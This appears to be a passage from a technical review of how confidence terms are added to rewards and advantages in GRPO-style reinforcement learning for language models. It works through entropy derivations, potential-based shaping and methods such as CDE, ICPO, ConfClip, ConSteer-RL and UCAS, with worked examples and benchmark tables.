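1. Entropy is H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a). Since changes in probability sum to zero, a small update changes it by ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ(a) ln π(a).
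2. Changing the logits by Δz(a) changes each probability by π(a) × (Δz(a) − the average Δz), where the average weights each token by its probability.
3. Putting the second expression into the first gives ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz), the negative covariance of log-probability and logit change.
4. If each logit moves in proportion to its advantage, with learning rate η, then ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln π, advantage).

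So entropy falls when more likely choices have higher advantages, and rises when less likely ones do. The derivation assumes that each logit can change independently of the others. Step 4 also assumes a natural policy gradient, a compute-intensive method rarely used to train language models. Under an ordinary policy gradient, the logit change is η × π × advantage, so the covariance is between ln π and π × advantage.

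Now apply step 4 to the four rollouts as if each were a single choice. Their summed log-probabilities are −20, −60, −20 and −60, which differ from their mean by +20, −20, +20 and −20. Each group of advantages averages zero, so the covariance is the average product of these differences and the advantages. If unsure successes count for more, it is

(20 × 0.82 − 20 × 1.22 − 20 × 1.22 + 20 × 0.82) ÷ 4 = −4

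| Weighting | Advantages of A, B, C, D | Covariance | Predicted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | unchanged |
| Only the sure error gets extra penalty | +1, +1, −1.22, −0.82 | −2 | rises |
| Unsure success counts for more | +0.82, +1.22, −1.22, −0.82 | −4 | rises |
| Sure success counts for more | +1.22, +0.82, −1.22, −0.82 | 0 | unchanged |

The third row uses the advantages that the first stage of UCAS gives at a strength of 0.2. Errors and successes each contribute half of that row's effect. In the last row, the extra reinforcement of A cancels the extra penalty on C. Favouring sure successes therefore need not lower entropy if the method penalises sure errors just as strongly. The size of these numbers means little, because using mean log-probabilities would change −4 to −0.01 but keep the sign.

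The covariance under plain GRPO is 0 here only because the example makes sureness unrelated to correctness. If two rollouts were sure and correct and two were unsure and wrong, the covariance would be +20 and entropy would fall. Training looks more like this second case, since Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model and was larger for easier questions.

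### From tokens to whole answers

The covariance result applies to the choice of a single token, so extending it to whole answers is a heuristic. Ke and colleagues justify the extension by noting that all tokens in an answer share one advantage. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* derives a version that holds for whole answers, but it uses the actual rate of change of each answer's log-probability. The advantage is a poor substitute for that rate when updating one answer also changes the probabilities of others through shared parameters.

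An unsure answer also consists mostly of sure tokens. B has 300 tokens with a summed log-probability of −60. If 280 of them have a probability of 0.99, they contribute only −2.8, and the other 20, at about 0.06 each, contribute nearly all the rest. Giving B more weight raises entropy at those 20 tokens but lowers it at many of the 280, and the sum doesn't show which effect is larger. Cui and colleagues also found the effect concentrated in a few tokens. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance term of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Leaving about one token in 5,000 out of the update, chosen from those with high covariance, changed the whole entropy curve.

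Even for tokens, the simple formula predicts individual steps badly. Cui and colleagues plotted covariance alongside the fall in entropy and found similar curves, but both start high and settle low, so they would look alike even if neither predicted the other's changes from step to step. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the two at each step and found generally weak rank correlations. It suggests this is because real training uses a different optimiser from the one in the derivation.

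Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found the same weakness in three models, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 between the covariance estimate and the measured change. They blame an assumption that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch. Their own estimate, which treats each position in the text separately, reached 0.61 to 0.72. In it, the direction of a token's effect depends on the sign of

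advantage × (ln π + H)

where H is the entropy at that position. A positive value means that entropy falls, and a negative one that it rises. The border between a "likely" and an "unlikely" token is therefore a probability of e^(−H), which moves with the context. At an entropy of 0.5 the border is 0.61, and at an entropy of 2 it is 0.14. Reinforcing a token with probability 0.3 raises entropy in the first case and lowers it in the second.

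This matches the last column of the four-case table, but for tokens instead of answers. Entropy collapses when updates to likely tokens in correct answers and unlikely tokens in wrong ones outweigh the other two kinds of update. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* also finds that entropy-lowering tokens consistently outweigh entropy-raising ones. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* that many policy gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy.

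### Re-examining the remedies

Hao and colleagues used their formula to explain why common remedies work or fail. Entropy collapsed quickly when they trained on correct answers alone, but stayed high when they trained on wrong answers alone. They argue that models mostly sample likely tokens, so reinforcing correct answers mostly reinforces those tokens. This counts against relying on extra weight for unsure successes alone to preserve entropy, and the penalty on errors may contribute more.

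On this account, DAPO's looser upper clip works because clipping mostly stops updates to unlikely tokens in correct answers, which are among the updates that raise entropy. Loosening the lower clip instead made collapse worse because it allows more penalties on unlikely tokens.

The analysis is less favorable to methods that increase the advantage of high-entropy tokens. Hao and colleagues point out that these tokens undergo larger entropy changes in both directions, so amplifying them can speed up a fall in entropy that has already begun. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes a bonus of this kind and predicts that it will limit itself, because it shrinks as the model grows more confident. In Hao and colleagues' runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, however, two methods of this type lost entropy faster than plain GRPO once the decline began.

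Their alternative, STEER, reduces the weight of a token when its predicted entropy change is large in either direction. The same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with STEER and 44.2% with GRPO. Seven other entropy interventions scored between 44.0% and 45.7%, and OPO, which changes the baseline for rewards instead of targeting entropy, reached 46.4%. The best result came from a method that favours neither sure nor unsure tokens. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they set and the model's performance. In their tests, a conventional entropy bonus kept entropy stable but did not beat the other baselines. Higher entropy may accompany better pass@k, but pass@k still has to be measured directly.

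### Whether sure answers give a cleaner update

The remaining argument for giving sure successes more weight is that they produce less noise. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients, so unsure successes already cause larger and more erratic updates, and extra weight amplifies those updates.

Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, worry about the opposite, that sure successes will dominate the gradient. Their remedy changes the baseline, the amount subtracted from every reward. In theory any fixed baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, and a good one reduces its variance. Let w be an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model, and let δ = ln w. If each answer's gradient is multiplied by w, the baseline with the least variance is approximately E[reward × w²] ÷ E[w²]. For small δ, w² is about 1 + 2δ, and if δ averages zero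 this becomes

baseline ≈ mean reward + 2 × Cov(reward, δ)

Confidence here means δ, how much likelier an answer has become than it was under the reference model. In training, the covariance rose from 0.015 to 0.066 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.037 to 0.138 for Phi-4-mini. In a group that is half correct, a covariance of 0.066 changes the advantages from +0.5 and −0.5 to about +0.37 and −0.63. (Li and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation.)

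The correction shifts the advantage of every rollout in the group by the same amount, so A and B still tie and Cov(ln π, advantage) does not change. It moves weight from successes to errors but does not move any from sure successes to unsure ones. The derivation also has a gap, because the weights w would be correct if the answers came from the reference model, but the algorithm samples them from a recent version of the model in training.

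Li and colleagues tested the correction only together with another of their changes, which shows the model its wrong answers when scoring correct ones and its correct answers when scoring wrong ones. Adding the correction raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 92.2% to 92.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 78.1% to 78.8% for Phi-4-mini, and cut gradient variance by roughly 25% to 30%. Lower variance is a plausible benefit of using confidence in the baseline, but it is not a reason to count A for more than B.

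## Adding a confidence term to the reward

The simplest place to use a confidence score is in the reward. The software combines the score with the checker's verdict, and GRPO standardises the result like any other reward, so the rest of the training code stays the same. CDE, ICPO, ConfClip and ConSteer-RL all work this way. CDE and ICPO favour correct answers that the model was unsure of, while ConfClip and ConSteer-RL favour correct answers that it was sure of. All four penalise wrong answers most when the model was sure of them.

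### CDE: a bonus for surprising answers

Reinforcement learning methods often add a small reward for trying something the learner has rarely tried. In a small environment the software can simply count visits to each state. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried counting with written solutions by converting each rollout into a short code and tallying the codes, but most rollouts landed on the same or neighbouring codes. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, uses the model's own surprise instead. The bonus is the mean log-probability with its sign flipped, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

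new reward = reward + ω × min(|reward| ÷ κ, α × bonus)

Here ω is a weight that changes during training, α scales the bonus and κ sets its cap. The main runs used α = 1 and κ = 3. With rewards of +1 and −1 and ω = 1, the total reward is between 1 and 1.33 for a correct answer and between −1 and −0.67 for a wrong one. The cap stops the bonus from growing once the mean log-probability drops below −0.33 (a perplexity of about 1.40).

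The cap depends on the size of the reward, so the score the checker gives a wrong answer matters. If that score is −1, a confident wrong answer gets a smaller bonus than an unsure one, and so a lower total reward. If the score is 0, the cap is also 0, so no wrong answer gets a bonus and C and D tie again.

Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus shifts probabilities in the intended direction. They assume that each update maximises the expected new reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. An answer's log-probability then changes by a constant times its new reward, minus an amount shared by all answers to the question. Two correct answers differ only in their bonuses, so the more surprising one gains more, and the same reasoning applies to two wrong ones. The proof adds little to what the formula already implies. It also leaves out standardisation and assumes that each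 answer's probability can change freely, which shared parameters don't allow.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 300 steps on the mathematics problems released with DAPO, with eight rollouts per question. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2% with GRPO and 50.6% with the bonus. Accuracy on MATH hardly changed (87.3% to 87.7%), so most of the gain came from competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

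### ICPO: scores from pairs of rollouts

CDE scores each rollout on its own. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ICPO*, suspect that this absolute scale is a weakness, and compare the rollouts in a group with one another instead. They compute each rollout's mean token probability, c, and order the group from least to most sure. Rollout k then gets

score = δ × [ sum of (ln c of j ÷ ln c of k) over every rollout j surer than k, − ln c of the surest rollout ]

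where δ is a scaling factor. Both logarithms in each ratio are negative and the surer rollout's is closer to zero, so every ratio lies between 0 and 1. Four rollouts with mean token probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 work out as follows:

| Mean token probability | Ratios to surer rollouts | Last term | Score ÷ δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.737 + 0.322 + 0.152 | 0.105 | 1.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.437 + 0.206 | 0.105 | 0.75 |
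| 0.8 | 0.472 | 0.105 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.105 | 0.11 |

Wang and colleagues include the last term so that the most confident rollouts don't lose too much reward. But this term is the same for every rollout in a group, so GRPO removes it when subtracting the group's mean, unless the cap described below has changed some of the scores.

The score does not rise steadily as confidence falls. A rollout with very low confidence has a large denominator in every ratio, so all its ratios are small. In one of the paper's worked examples, a correct rollout with a log confidence of −2.36 scores 0.16, less than the 0.21 of a correct rollout at −0.14. This is deliberate, because an answer with such low confidence may be noise.

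The jump in score between rollouts with nearly equal confidence looks less deliberate. In the same example, two rollouts with log confidences of −0.287 and −0.286 score 0.72 and 0.32. The ratio between them is almost exactly 1, and only the less confident rollout's score includes it, so a difference in the third decimal place changes the score by about δ, which is 0.4 here.

The correctness reward limits how much of the score gets through:

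new reward = R + ω × min(score, |R| ÷ τ), with τ = 2

R is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. A correct, well-formatted rollout can therefore gain up to 0.5, a wrong but well-formatted one at most 0.05, and a wrong, badly formatted one nothing. The cap prevents any wrong answer from earning a higher reward than a correct one. As a result, the score mostly affects the reward for correct answers, although the paper presents controlling overconfident errors as a main benefit.

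Another worked example shows the scale of the changes. Two of five rollouts are correct, and GRPO gives both an advantage of 1.225. ICPO gives 1.266 to the less sure one and 1.182 to the other. The surest error goes from −0.816 to about −0.849. (Wang and colleagues print −0.899, but then the five advantages would not add up to zero.)

Training used 77,687 non-mathematical reasoning questions, with five rollouts per question. The general column averages MMLU-Pro, GPQA, TheoremQA and WebInstruct, and the mathematics column averages MATH-500, Minerva and the 2024 AIME.

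| Model | General: GRPO | General: ICPO | Mathematics: GRPO | Mathematics: ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.8 | 46.7 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 57.2 | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1 | 61.8 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 57.8 | 50.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 58.3 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 32.4 | 33.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

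ICPO's average scores are never below GRPO's, but its mathematics gain on Qwen2.5-7B comes mostly from the 30 AIME problems, where accuracy rose from 17.7% to 23.3%. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly, from 76.5% to 76.2%. CDE scored 55.9% and 51.0% in the same comparison, so comparing rollouts in pairs added about one point over CDE's plain perplexity bonus.

Among the three Qwen2.5 base models, the 7B one gained most. Wang and colleagues suggest that confidence differs little within a group for small and large models, because small models are unsure of everything and large ones are sure of everything. That may be right, but they also changed δ with size (0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 from smallest to largest), so the comparison doesn't isolate size. The large gain on the instruction-tuned model partly reflects a weak baseline, since GRPO lowered that model's WebInstruct score from 72.6% to 63.2%.

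### ConfClip and ConSteer-RL: higher stakes for sure answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *CONFCLIP* that a correct answer given with low confidence may be a lucky guess. They therefore multiply the reward by a confidence score s, the exponential of the mean log-probability (equal to 1 divided by perplexity), so a correct answer gets +s and a wrong one −s. Wrong answers need a reward of −1 before scaling, because multiplying 0 by s would give them all the same reward.

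Used this way, the reward made training collapse in a test with GSPO, a GRPO variant that applies the clipping ratio to whole answers. After a few steps, the model produced only wrong answers, and its confidence fell by several orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to standardisation, which can turn a small penalty into a positive advantage.

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has one correct answer the model was unsure of (reward +0.1), four confident errors (−0.9 each) and three unsure errors (−0.1 each). The mean reward is −0.475, so the unsure errors are above average. After standardising, the correct rollout gets +1.34 and each unsure error gets +0.87. Together the three unsure errors receive nearly twice as much reinforcement as the correct rollout, so the model learns to give wrong answers with low confidence.

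The remedy is to keep s between 0.8 and 1. In the same group, the success then has a reward of 0.8 and an advantage of +2.64, each sure error has a reward of −0.9 and an advantage of −0.45, and each unsure error has a reward of −0.8 and an advantage of −0.27. In a group of up to ten with at least one success, no error can score above the mean. In a larger group, a very unsure error can occasionally score slightly above it.

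Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for one pass through the MATH training problems, with 7 rollouts per question for the 3B model and 14 for the 7B model. Compared with GRPO, ConfClip raised accuracy on MATH from 63.1% to 64.3% for the 3B model and from 71.5% to 72.4% for the 7B model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.8 and 3.0 points, respectively. Answers also became shorter late in training, as one would expect from rewarding confident answers.

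The confidence term's effect on the variety of solutions is unclear. The share of AIME problems solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 13.3% to 20.0% with GRPO on the 3B model but fell from 23.3% to 16.7% with GSPO on the 7B model, a change of two problems in each case.

Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ConSteer-RL*, keep the checker's full reward and add a smaller term:

- confidence = exp(mean log-probability ÷ T)
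- correct answer: 1 + 0.15 × confidence
- wrong answer: −1 − 0.15 × confidence

The 0.15 is the product of a weight of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.5. The coefficient can differ for right and wrong answers, but here it is 0.5 for both. T is a temperature. Pretrained models give most of their own tokens a high probability, and at T = 1 over 70% of the Qwen3 rollouts had a confidence above 0.9. A lower T spreads the confidence values out.

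They also trained on the DAPO problems, with eight rollouts per question, and tested on seven mathematics benchmarks. The averages below use the same benchmarks at every temperature.

| Model | GRPO | T = 1.0 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.2 | 37.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.4 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.4 | 45.3 | 45.1 | 48.7 |

The reported gains of 2.3 to 4.0 points use the best temperature for each model. At the default temperature of 1.0, the changes are +1.3, +0.7 and −1.1. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also depends on few problems. That model's scores on the three AIME sets and AMC23 correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, although the stated protocol averages 32 attempts. If each problem counts once, seven more solved problems account for three quarters of the four-point gain.

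Miao and colleagues also tried computing confidence from only the last tokens or only the boxed answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B at T = 1, these versions reached 37.0% and 36.2%, compared with 37.5% for the whole response. They found that tokens near the end are mostly formatting and the model gives them probabilities close to 1, so these confidence scores hardly differ between rollouts.

The methods can be compared on the four rollouts from earlier, where A and C have a mean log-probability of −0.10 and B and D one of −0.20. (ICPO needs mean token probabilities, which the example doesn't specify.)

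| Method | A: correct, sure | B: correct, unsure | C: wrong, sure | D: wrong, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CDE, weight 1 | +0.95 | +1.05 | −1.05 | −0.95 |
| ConfClip | +1.05 | +0.95 | −1.05 | −0.95 |
| ConSteer-RL, T = 0.5 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −1.01 | −0.99 |

CDE and ConfClip change the advantages by 5%, and ConSteer-RL changes them by 1%. Wider gaps in confidence would produce larger changes, but correctness still has the larger effect in a mixed group like this one.

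### What standardising does to a small bonus

In uniform groups, the effect described earlier also enlarges small differences between added bonuses. The following is derived from GRPO's formula, not from experiments.

Suppose right and wrong answers get rewards of 1 and 0, and unsure rollouts get a bonus of 0.02. In the mixed group, the rewards of A, B, C and D are then 1.00, 1.02, 0.00 and 0.02. Their standard deviation is 0.50, and the advantages are +0.98, +1.02, −1.02 and −0.98, which are close to the +1 and −1 they would be without the bonus.

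Now suppose all four answers are correct, so the rewards are 1.00, 1.02, 1.00 and 1.02. The mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, which gives advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1. The two correct answers with rewards of 1.00 get the same downward push as wrong answers in a mixed group.

Making the bonus smaller does not help. The correctness reward is constant within the group and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean, which leaves

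advantage = ω × (bonus − mean bonus) ÷ (ω × standard deviation of the bonuses)

and the weight ω cancels. A weight of 0.001 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when the spread of rewards is about as tiny.) A cap helps only if every rollout in the group reaches it, because then all the rewards are equal again.

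Groups with very few successes fall in between. If a share p of the group is correct, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so a bonus gap of 0.02 becomes an advantage gap of about 0.02 ÷ √(p(1 − p)). The advantage gap is about 0.04 when half the group is correct and 0.16 when one rollout in 64 is correct.

CDE and ConfClip are both exposed to this problem, since neither paper describes a filter for uniform groups. When every answer is correct, CDE penalises the surest ones and ConfClip penalises the least sure. When every answer is wrong, both reinforce the least sure errors, because standardising gives those errors positive advantages even if s is limited to between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues see this as a benefit, arguing that smaller penalties for unsure errors encourage exploration on hard questions, but a positive advantage reinforces an error rather than penalising it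 less. ICPO is exposed by design, because it is meant to learn from groups whose answers the checker cannot tell apart.

ConSteer-RL avoids the problem. Miao and colleagues noticed that a group of entirely wrong answers could produce spurious positive signals, so they adopted DAPO's filter, which removes groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. If their GRPO baseline ran without the filter, some of the gain over GRPO may come from the filter. The comparison with DAPO is cleaner because DAPO already includes the filter, and ConSteer-RL still averaged 31.9% on four competition benchmarks, against DAPO's 28.7%.

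A designer can also add the confidence term after standardising. In the all-correct group, the correctness part of the advantage is then 0 and the bonus stays at 0.02 times its weight. The bonus should have its own group mean subtracted first, or it will raise every answer's advantage. CDE's version for PPO trains several value predictors and adds a measure of their disagreement to the finished advantage, up to a third of the advantage's size. With 16 predictors, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Li and colleagues do, also works and gives advantages of ±0.01 in the all-correct group.

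With the confidences in the example, CDE's bonus changes advantages by 0.05 in a mixed group and creates advantages of 1 in a uniform one. If a tenth of all groups were uniform, the bonus would cause about twice as much total change in advantages there as in all the other groups combined. Dai and colleagues do not separate the two effects, so their gain could come largely from uniform groups, where the checker provided no information.

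### Potential-based shaping

Researchers have long worried that an added reward may teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, a learner controlling a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example of the same problem. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn a net 1 point, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

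Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and make the bonus for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. In the bicycle example a move forward still earns 3, but a move back now costs 3, and the loop loses 2. The bonuses along any path cancel in pairs:

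total discounted bonus = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where T is the number of moves. If Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends, every path from the same start gets the same total. The ranking of strategies stays the same, and so does the best strategy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can change the best strategy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

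None of the four confidence terms has this form. For a language model, the state is the text so far, each token is a move, and there is usually no discount. All rollouts in a group start from the same question, so a potential-based bonus with Φ = 0 at the end would add the same total to every rollout, and GRPO would remove it when subtracting the group's mean reward. A bonus with this guarantee therefore has no effect in plain GRPO and could help only if the algorithm gave credit to individual tokens.

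The summed log-probability almost has the required form. If Φ is the log-probability of the text so far, each token's log-probability is Φ after the token minus Φ before it. But Φ is not 0 at the end of the answer. It equals the summed log-probability, which is the quantity the method was designed to reward.

Another difficulty is that the bonus comes from a model that keeps changing during training. The same answer can earn a large bonus at step 10 and almost none at step 200, so there is no fixed reward that would define a best strategy. A changing potential is not a problem in itself. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews extensions of the 1999 result to potentials that change during training, but these still require the difference form, with each state's potential taken at the time the learner visits it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic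 Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for potentials that depend on almost anything in the learner's past, again with a condition on the end of the episode. An ordinary bonus for surprise doesn't have the difference form or meet the end-of-episode condition.

### What caps and schedules do instead

Without that guarantee, the four methods limit the confidence term so that every correct, well-formatted answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one. But training compares average rewards, so a less accurate approach can still make up for its errors with larger bonuses.

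The last column below compares two approaches to a question at the extremes of each method's range. Its values are calculated from the formulas before standardising, with weights of 1 for CDE and ICPO.

| Method | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Approaches with equal average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | 1 to 1.33 | −1 to −0.67 | unsure and right 83% of the time; sure and always right |
| ICPO | 1 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.15 | unsure and right 63% of the time; sure and always right |
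| ConfClip | 0.8 to 1 | −1 to −0.8 | sure and right 90% of the time; unsure and always right |
| ConSteer-RL | 1 to 1.15 | −1.15 to −1 | sure and right 93% of the time; unsure and always right |

ICPO lets a model give up the most accuracy, because its bonus can add half to a correct answer's reward and wrong answers receive no penalty beyond missing the reward. Real groups rarely reach these extremes, but the ranking shows how tight each limit is.

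Lowering the weight during training narrows the gap. At a weight of 0.1, CDE's 83% becomes 98%, and a weight of 0 restores the original objective. Forbes and colleagues describe an earlier method, PIES, that preserves the best strategy this way but gives up the bonus for part of the run. In a language model, restoring the original reward may also come too late to recover solutions that the model has stopped sampling. ConfClip and ConSteer-RL never lower their weights, so their preference for confident answers lasts until the end of training.

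Dai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each compared four schedules:

| Weight during training | CDE, average | ICPO, general | ICPO, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (GRPO) | 48.2 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 55.4 | 49.5 |
| Linear decay | 48.7 | 56.1 | 50.5 |
| Cosine decay | 49.7 | – | – |
| High, then abruptly removed | 50.6 | – | – |
| Rises, then stays high | – | 56.4 | 50.6 |
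| Rises, then decays | – | 57.2 | 51.9 |

A constant weight did worst for both methods, and on mathematics it gave no benefit over GRPO. The two papers disagree about how strong the bonus should be early in training. Dai and colleagues want it strongest at the start, to broaden exploration. Wang and colleagues raise it gradually over the first 40% of the run, arguing that while entropy is high, an answer may be unlikely for no interesting reason. Each paper presents its explanation alongside the results it explains. Each also takes its main score from the best of four schedules, which it chose using the same benchmarks that measure the gain, and reports only one score per schedule.

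The cancelling weight suggests another explanation for CDE's results. A linear or cosine schedule gradually reduces the bonus's effect in mixed groups but leaves it at full strength in uniform groups until the weight is practically zero. Abrupt removal ends the effect in both kinds of group at once. This difference should grow as the model improves and more groups become all-correct. If this explanation is right, abrupt removal should have a smaller advantage when the comparison is repeated with uniform groups filtered out.

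## Rescaling each answer's update by its relative confidence

UCAS, ACE and SCARL compute GRPO advantages from correctness alone, then multiply each advantage by a positive factor that depends on confidence. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and stays 0 after the multiplication. When a confidence bonus is added to the reward instead, a tiny difference in confidence within such a group can grow into a full-sized update.

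### Why the sign matters

When the reward measures only correctness, correct answers have positive advantages and wrong ones have negative advantages, so flipping a sign reinforces a wrong answer or penalises a correct one. Multiplying an advantage by a positive factor preserves its sign, but adding a term can flip it, especially when the advantage is small. In a group of eight with one success, each error has an advantage of −0.38, and adding more than 0.38 would reinforce it. With seven successes, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.38, and subtracting more than that would penalise it.

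Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, take the additive route with a method called ProGRPO:

new advantage = advantage + α × (baseline − confidence)

The algorithm computes an answer's confidence from only the least likely 20% or so of its tokens, as the exponential of their mean log-probability. Most other tokens are nearly certain in every answer, so including them would dilute the differences between answers. The algorithm skips uniform groups.

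The paper defines the baseline in two ways. The proofs use the group's average confidence, so the added terms cancel across the group. The algorithm uses the model's confidence in the text of the question. A model usually predicts its own sampled text more easily than a question someone else wrote, so this version would probably lower most advantages, for both right and wrong answers.

Li, Goncharova and colleagues prove that errors keep their negative advantages if α is small enough. They expect this to hold early in training, but the limit on α is tightest then, because successes are rare and errors have their smallest advantages in magnitude. The proof also doesn't cover correct answers in easy groups, whose advantages could change sign too. Their experiments used groups of eight and α = 0.3. With these settings, neither kind of answer can change sign if the baseline is also a confidence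 between 0 and 1, because the added term is always smaller than 0.3 and the smallest advantage is 0.38 in magnitude. In a group of 16, the smallest advantage is 0.26, so the same α could change an advantage's sign.

They tested several values of α on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over six mathematics benchmarks:

| | α = 0 (GRPO) | α = 0.3 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 37.6 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 39.0 |
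| pass@32 | 54.7 | 68.5 | 59.8 | 56.2 |

Most of the gain disappears at the values of α that allow sign flips. The flips could explain this, but the confidence term could also be too strong even when it doesn't flip any signs.

Preserving the sign of each answer's advantage guarantees little. As shown earlier, weights of 1.22 and 0.82 can still reinforce an approach that fails more often than it works. The sign also may not match correctness when the reward includes other terms. DAPO's length penalty, for example, can push a correct but overlong answer below the group's mean reward, which makes its advantage negative. UCAS and SCARL both choose their rule from the sign of the advantage, so they would treat that answer as an error.

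### UCAS

UCAS (Uncertainty-aware Advantage Shaping) has two stages. In the first, Xie and colleagues convert each answer's self-certainty into a z-score, z, within its group and multiply the advantage by a weight:

- correct answer: exp(−α × z)
- wrong answer: exp(α × z)

With α = 0.2, an answer with confidence one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 0.82 if it is correct and 1.22 if it is wrong. The weights swap for an answer with confidence one standard deviation below average.

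Xie and colleagues justify the exponential form with a maximum-entropy argument. They look for the most even set of weights that shifts emphasis by a chosen amount towards low-confidence correct answers and high-confidence wrong ones. These weights add up to 1 across a group, but UCAS doesn't rescale its weights to a fixed total, so it also changes how much each question counts. For example, suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones. If the correct answers have high confidence and the wrong ones have low confidence, all four weights are 0.82. If the confidence levels are reversed, all four weights are 1.22, and the question counts for about 1.5 times as much as in the first case.

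UCAS can also magnify lucky guesses. GRPO already gives its largest advantage to the only correct answer in a group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does so whether the model reasoned or guessed. In a group of 16, this advantage is 3.87. If the model's confidence in that answer is also two standard deviations below average, UCAS raises the advantage to 6.4 at α = 0.25, the strength listed for its main runs.

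Guesses can succeed outside multiple-choice tests too. Wang, Basu and colleagues sorted the problems in the MATH training set by type of answer and found that about 24% have a whole-number answer from −10 to 10. If a model picked one of those 21 numbers at random on each of 16 tries, it would be right at least once on 54% of these problems. UCAS trains on the harder part of this dataset, with 16 answers per question.

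Their method, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage, no matter how rare it is. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 43.1% on four benchmarks with few possible answers, compared with 38.5% for GRPO, while scores on four open-answer benchmarks were almost equal. However, DAPO, which uses GRPO's usual advantages, reached 42.8% on the first four benchmarks, so it isn't clear that guessing explains the gap.

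The second stage of UCAS subtracts a penalty from each token's advantage. The penalty is the token's raw logit, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the answer, times β. For correct answers, the result is clamped to at least 0 so that the penalty can't flip its sign. At the default β of 0.01, the clamp never takes effect in a group of 16, because a correct answer's weighted advantage is always at least about 0.10, ten times the largest possible penalty.

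The main results are average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with one answer per problem:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| DAPO with answer weights only | 44.7 | 54.6 |
| DAPO with token penalty only | 45.1 | 52.7 |
| DAPO with both (UCAS) | 47.3 | 56.7 |

The token penalty changes no advantage by more than 0.01, yet by itself it improved the smaller model more than the answer weights did. The penalty always pushes in the same direction, while the correctness advantages average zero within each group, so its effect may accumulate over a run. Some of the difference may also be noise, since the ablation gives only one score per setting.

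The overall gain is better supported. Xie and colleagues repeated the 7-billion-parameter comparison with four random seeds, and the averages were 48.2% for DAPO and 54.7% for UCAS. Both averages are about two points below the main results, but the gap between them is slightly larger than it was there. The biggest improvement was on the 2024 AIME, where the score rose from 28.1% to 40.6%, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 3.5 points. Ke and colleagues found no such gain when they ran UCAS in their own comparison.

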